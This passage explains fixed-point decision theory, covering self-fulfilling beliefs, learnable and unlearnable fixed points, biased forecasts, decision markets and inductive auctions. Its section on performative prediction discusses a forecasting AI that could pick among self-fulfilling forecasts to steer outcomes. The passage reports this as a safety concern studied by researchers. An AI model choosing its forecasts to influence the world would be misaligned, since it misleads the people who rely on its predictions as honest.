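The same rule can reproduce ordinary decision-making. If people act the way they expect to act, every probability distribution over their possible actions is a fixed point. Someone who is choosing between $5 and $10, and expects to take the $10 with probability q, will do so with probability q and get 5 + 5q dollars on average. The best fixed point is q = 1, and the usual rule of maximising expected utility leads to the same choice.

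It isn't obvious that a reasoner should choose only among fixed points. Suppose a student who expects to pass an exam with probability x has a true chance of 0.5 + 0.2x. The only fixed point is 62.5%, but a student certain of passing would have a 70% chance. Mennen replies that nobody can choose a false belief for its consequences, because the choice reveals what they really expect. A student who tries to feel certain because it gives a 70% chance really expects 70%, which makes the true chance 64%. Expecting 64% lowers it to 62.8%, and so on toward 62.5%.

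This reply works if the exam result depends on what the student really expects. If it depended on a number the student announced, the student would be right to announce 100% while privately expecting 70%.

Mennen also applies the rule to games such as Chicken. Suppose the first driver makes the best reply to the second driver's plan, and the second knows this and picks the best fixed point. The second driver expects to go straight, so the first swerves, which is the second driver's favourite Nash equilibrium. If both drivers pick fixed points, Mennen finds the exact outcome unclear, because it depends on how a change in one driver's strategy affects the other's.

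### Making decisions by choosing beliefs

Abram Demski developed the idea into a fuller decision theory in *FixDT* (November 2023). Garrabrant coined the name, which stands for fixed-point decision theory. Demski thinks FixDT may help to formalise issues raised in his earlier post, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019).

An agent that started with a fixed probability distribution would already have settled whether it believed in the placebo. Demski therefore starts with a function b from distributions to distributions. If the agent adopted the distribution p, then b(p) is what it thinks would actually happen. For somebody whose beliefs have no influence on the world, b is constant. The agent then chooses p under two constraints:

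- **Epistemic:** p must be a fixed point, so b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental:** among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. Demski interprets continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge, much as the continuity rule for traders limits how precisely they can react to prices.

These functions also resemble traders in that each pushes the current probabilities in some direction, depending on what they are, and an agent can mix the functions using weights that act like wealth. Suppose one function sets the probability of an event to 1/5 and changes as little else as possible, while another rules out every case in which that event or a second one occurs without the other. Whatever their weights, the mixture has a fixed point that combines information from both functions, so that each event has probability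 1/5 and the two always occur together.

FixDT also needs no separate list of actions. For example, a robot's motor could turn on whenever the robot's probability that it will turn on exceeds 3/4. The robot then turns on the motor by becoming confident that the motor will turn on. Demski sees typing a word and a general's stationing troops as the same kind of act, because fingers and troops both respond to where somebody expects them to go.

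### A good fixed point can disappear without a test

To use its motor, the robot has to know that the motor responds to its beliefs. A programmer could build this knowledge in, but Demski wants the robot to discover it, and doubts that it can.

The robot sees only whether the motor turned on, not the response function f itself, and it uses this observation to adjust the weights of its hypotheses. If the robot gives an event probability 1/2, a hypothesis that pulls towards 1/3 should gain weight when the event fails to happen. At a fixed point of f, however, the true hypothesis doesn't pull in either direction, so it is hard to reward that hypothesis for being right.

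Suppose a patient who expects to recover with probability x has a true chance of f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, the S-shaped curve with fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. The patient also considers a false hypothesis, g(x) = x/2, under which the true chance is always half of what the patient expects. With equal weights, the patient's overall belief function is

(f(x) + g(x))/2 = x/4 + 3x²/2 − x³.

Setting this equal to x gives x = 0 or x² − 1.5x + 0.75 = 0. The quadratic has no real solutions, so zero is the only fixed point left. The patient expects to stay ill and does. Both hypotheses predict this perfectly, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0, so their weights stay the same however often the patient repeats the experience.

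The starting weights are arbitrary but can permanently affect the result, as can the traders' starting wealth in an inductor. The patient is stuck at 0 whenever f has less than 80% of the weight. If f has 90%, there are also fixed points at about 0.56 and 0.94. A patient who chooses 0.94 recovers about 99% of the time, whereas g predicted 47%, so g quickly loses its weight.

The patient can fail to learn the true hypothesis even though it is on their list from the start, which usually makes learning easy. But Demski calls the argument a sketch of reasons for pessimism, not a proof that FixDT can never work.

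### Why some fixed points look learnable

An agent's chances of learning a fixed point depend on the slope of f there. If the agent's belief differs from the fixed point by a small amount d, the true frequency differs from it by about s × d, where s is the slope. The slope of 3x² − 2x³ is 6x − 6x², which is 0 at the fixed points 0 and 1, and 1.5 at the fixed point 1/2.

A patient who expects to recover with probability 0.95 recovers 99.3% of the time, so hypotheses that pushed the belief up towards 1 gain weight. One who expects to recover with probability 0.55 recovers 57.5% of the time, so a hypothesis that correctly pulled the belief down towards 1/2 loses weight. Demski concludes that an agent may be able to learn attractive fixed points, such as 0 and 1, but probably not repulsive ones, such as 1/2.

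Fixed points where f has a slope below −1 need a separate rule. The smoothed liar sentence has one at about 0.792. It is repulsive, because applying f repeatedly moves nearby values further away, on alternating sides. But when the price is just below this point, the true frequency is higher than the price, and when the price is just above it, the true frequency is lower. Hypotheses that push towards the point are therefore right. A logical inductor finds the liar's threshold for the same reason. The difficulty arises at fixed points where the slope is above 1.

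A review published with *FixDT* supports the distinction with an example. An agent watches two systems, each with two possible positions. It can control one of them and the other is a fair coin, but it thinks each is equally likely to be the one it controls. The reviewer's first response function for the controllable system is 1/2 + ½∛(2x − 1), where x is the probability the agent gives a position, and it has attractive fixed points at 0 and 1. At first, the agent can consistently give its preferred position a probability of about 0.68 in both systems. The system it controls then takes that position about 85% of the time and the other does so half the time, so the agent learns which is which and gains almost full control.

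Replacing the cube root with a cube makes 0 and 1 repulsive. The agent's only consistent probability is then 1/2 for both systems. Both hypotheses predict 1/2, so the agent learns nothing.

Whether a fixed point is attractive depends on how the world responds to beliefs, not on how good the point is. Demski warns that the attractive points can be terrible even when a repulsive one would be wonderful. The reviewer doesn't see what is so bad about settling for attractive points. That view is reasonable when the outcomes the agent wants are attractive, as in the first version.

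An agent could locate a repulsive point indirectly. If the true frequency is below 0.4 when the agent believes 0.4, and above 0.6 when the agent believes 0.6, then a continuous f must have a fixed point in between. But to gather this evidence deliberately, the agent has to adopt beliefs it expects to be wrong, which the epistemic constraint forbids.

### Should a forecaster choose at all?

Bank runs are the classic example of a harmful self-fulfilling belief. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an imaginary bank run.

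Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. If the AI repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the forecast produced, it ends at 0.1 from any start below 0.6, and at 0.9 from any start above it.

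Mennen's rule would select 0.1, assuming nobody wants a bank run. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues see a possible safety advantage in letting the starting point determine which fixed point the AI reaches, because the AI then makes honest forecasts without selecting among them to serve a goal. Ideally, they would like a forecasting AI not to think about influencing the world at all, though they also consider having it prefer good fixed points to bad ones. Rewarding accuracy doesn't remove the need to choose among fixed points. They show that with only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast almost a fixed point, but that rule still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

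The disagreement is partly about whose utility counts. The patient in Mennen's example chooses a belief for their own benefit, whereas a forecaster that chooses a forecast by its consequences makes decisions for everyone who acts on it.

### Making good outcomes attractive

Demski considers two remedies, both adapted from active inference. In that theory, agents act by predicting their own actions, and they skew those predictions towards success.

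One approach is to build friendly actuators, which are biased toward the better action. If a motor turns on with the probability x that the robot expects, its response function is f(x) = x. Every value is then a fixed point with slope 1, neither attractive nor repulsive, so the robot has little to learn from. If turning on is the better action, a friendly motor might instead turn on with probability 0.9x + 0.1. The only fixed point is now 1, and the slope there is 0.9, so the robot can learn it. The robot can no longer learn to keep the motor off, but that would be the worse action.

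Demski objects that the motor now needs information about which action is better. To make more good outcomes learnable, we have to move more of the decision into the motor. We might as well have the motor pick the best action according to the robot's beliefs, which is just classical decision theory.

The other remedy is to bias the probabilities. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts the number of bank runs each week. It reports as accurately as it can, and when several forecasts would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But there are about 5% more runs than it forecasts, so its reporters keep raising their numbers. The executives then ask them to report 10% less than their honest forecast.

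If the honest forecast is last week's total, then without the cut, 100 runs a week grow to about 163 in ten weeks. With the cut, each week's total is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the previous week's, so 100 runs a week fall to about 57 in the same period.

The network is no longer bound by the epistemic constraint, and Demski asks why anyone should still call its numbers probabilities. The objection is less damaging than it looks in this simplified version, because the published forecast is too low by 5% of its own value with or without the cut, and the cut moves it towards zero, the only forecast that would be exactly right.

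Demski's other objection is harder to answer. Viewers can notice the bias and correct for it. Once they respond to the forecaster's real estimate instead of the published number, the runs grow by 5% a week again. As with the student's announced belief, biasing a number helps only if the world responds to that number and not to what the forecaster really thinks. Demski expects the remedy to work in some cases but to fail in many of the interesting ones.

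### Bets on actions that nobody takes

The false hypothesis g survived because it removed the fixed points where it would have been wrong. Demski compares this to a known weakness of using conditional bets to make decisions.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the usual decision market, which has a conditional prediction market for each possible action and a rule that turns the forecasts into a decision. If the rule always picks the action with the best forecast, a rich trader can block an action by betting against it without losing money, like the trader that kept Garrabrant's agent taking five dollars instead of ten. Demski calls this the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposal to govern by prediction markets.

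Randomising can remove the incentive. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can elicit accurate conditional predictions if it gives every action some chance of being chosen. The chance can be small for actions that look bad, but the decision maker must still sometimes take them.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a different remedy, which Demski rates among the best. The reasoner holds an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis recommends an option and bids by promising a reward between 0 and 1. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns.

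Suppose taking ten dollars gives a reward of 1 and taking five gives 0.5. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the ten pays 1 and gets 1 back, so it can keep winning. One that promises 1 for taking the five loses 0.5 each time it wins, and eventually can't afford the bid. A hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking the ten cannot bet against that option. It can only recommend a different one, and to win it must promise more than 1.

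Starting wealth has no permanent effect in this auction, because every hypothesis receives an allowance. For example, the ith hypothesis can receive 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so no early failure excludes it forever. The amount paid out per round still shrinks to zero. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that if one option guarantees a reward of at least L, and an efficient program can identify it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L.

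Demski has no specific proposal for combining these auctions with FixDT. If we treat the possible beliefs as the options, the auction would help the stuck patient, because a hypothesis that recommends expecting to recover and predicts a reward of 1 would win and receive that reward. But an auction based on rewards alone would favour a false belief for the student, because certainty gives a 70% chance of passing and the accurate belief only 62.5%. The auction enforces something like the instrumental constraint, and FixDT would need another mechanism to enforce the epistemic one.

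The auctions don't single out one outcome in games either. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that when two such agents play each other, they can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation and patterns that are much better for one player than for the other.

### Small pushes instead of a search

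Not all 2026 work on logical inductors addresses these questions. *What comes with cheap math?* (June 2026) describes a project on when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another, and lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the issues the project ignores.

*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (June 2026) responds to FixDT more directly. It accepts that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs but objects to the instrumental constraint, because an agent would have to find every fixed point before it could do anything. It instead proposes "drives", slight upward pressures on the probabilities of things the agent wants.

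Its example is a runner with a 36% chance of winning a race after training and a 4% chance otherwise. The runner expects to train with probability 0.25, so the overall chance of winning is 12%. Active inference would represent the goal as an artificially high belief in winning. Setting that belief to 28% raises the probability of training to 0.75, but the runner should train for certain, and no amount of training can justify a belief above 36%. A drive instead pushes the belief in winning upwards without fixing its value. Evidence keeps the 36% and the 4% in place, but any belief about the probability of training would be self-fulfilling, so that probability can rise to 1.

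This works because the response function for training is f(x) = x, so nothing pulls the belief back when a drive shifts it. The belief in recovery is harder to shift for the patient with f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. If a drive adds 0.05 to the response, that belief rises only from 0 to about 0.06. The drive would have to exceed about 0.096 to move it past the middle fixed point at 0.5, and a drive that large also distorts ordinary beliefs. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* acknowledges that its agents might get stuck in local equilibria, and tentatively suggests that an agent able to explore a hypothetical without interference from its existing beliefs might gradually shift its probability towards a better equilibrium.
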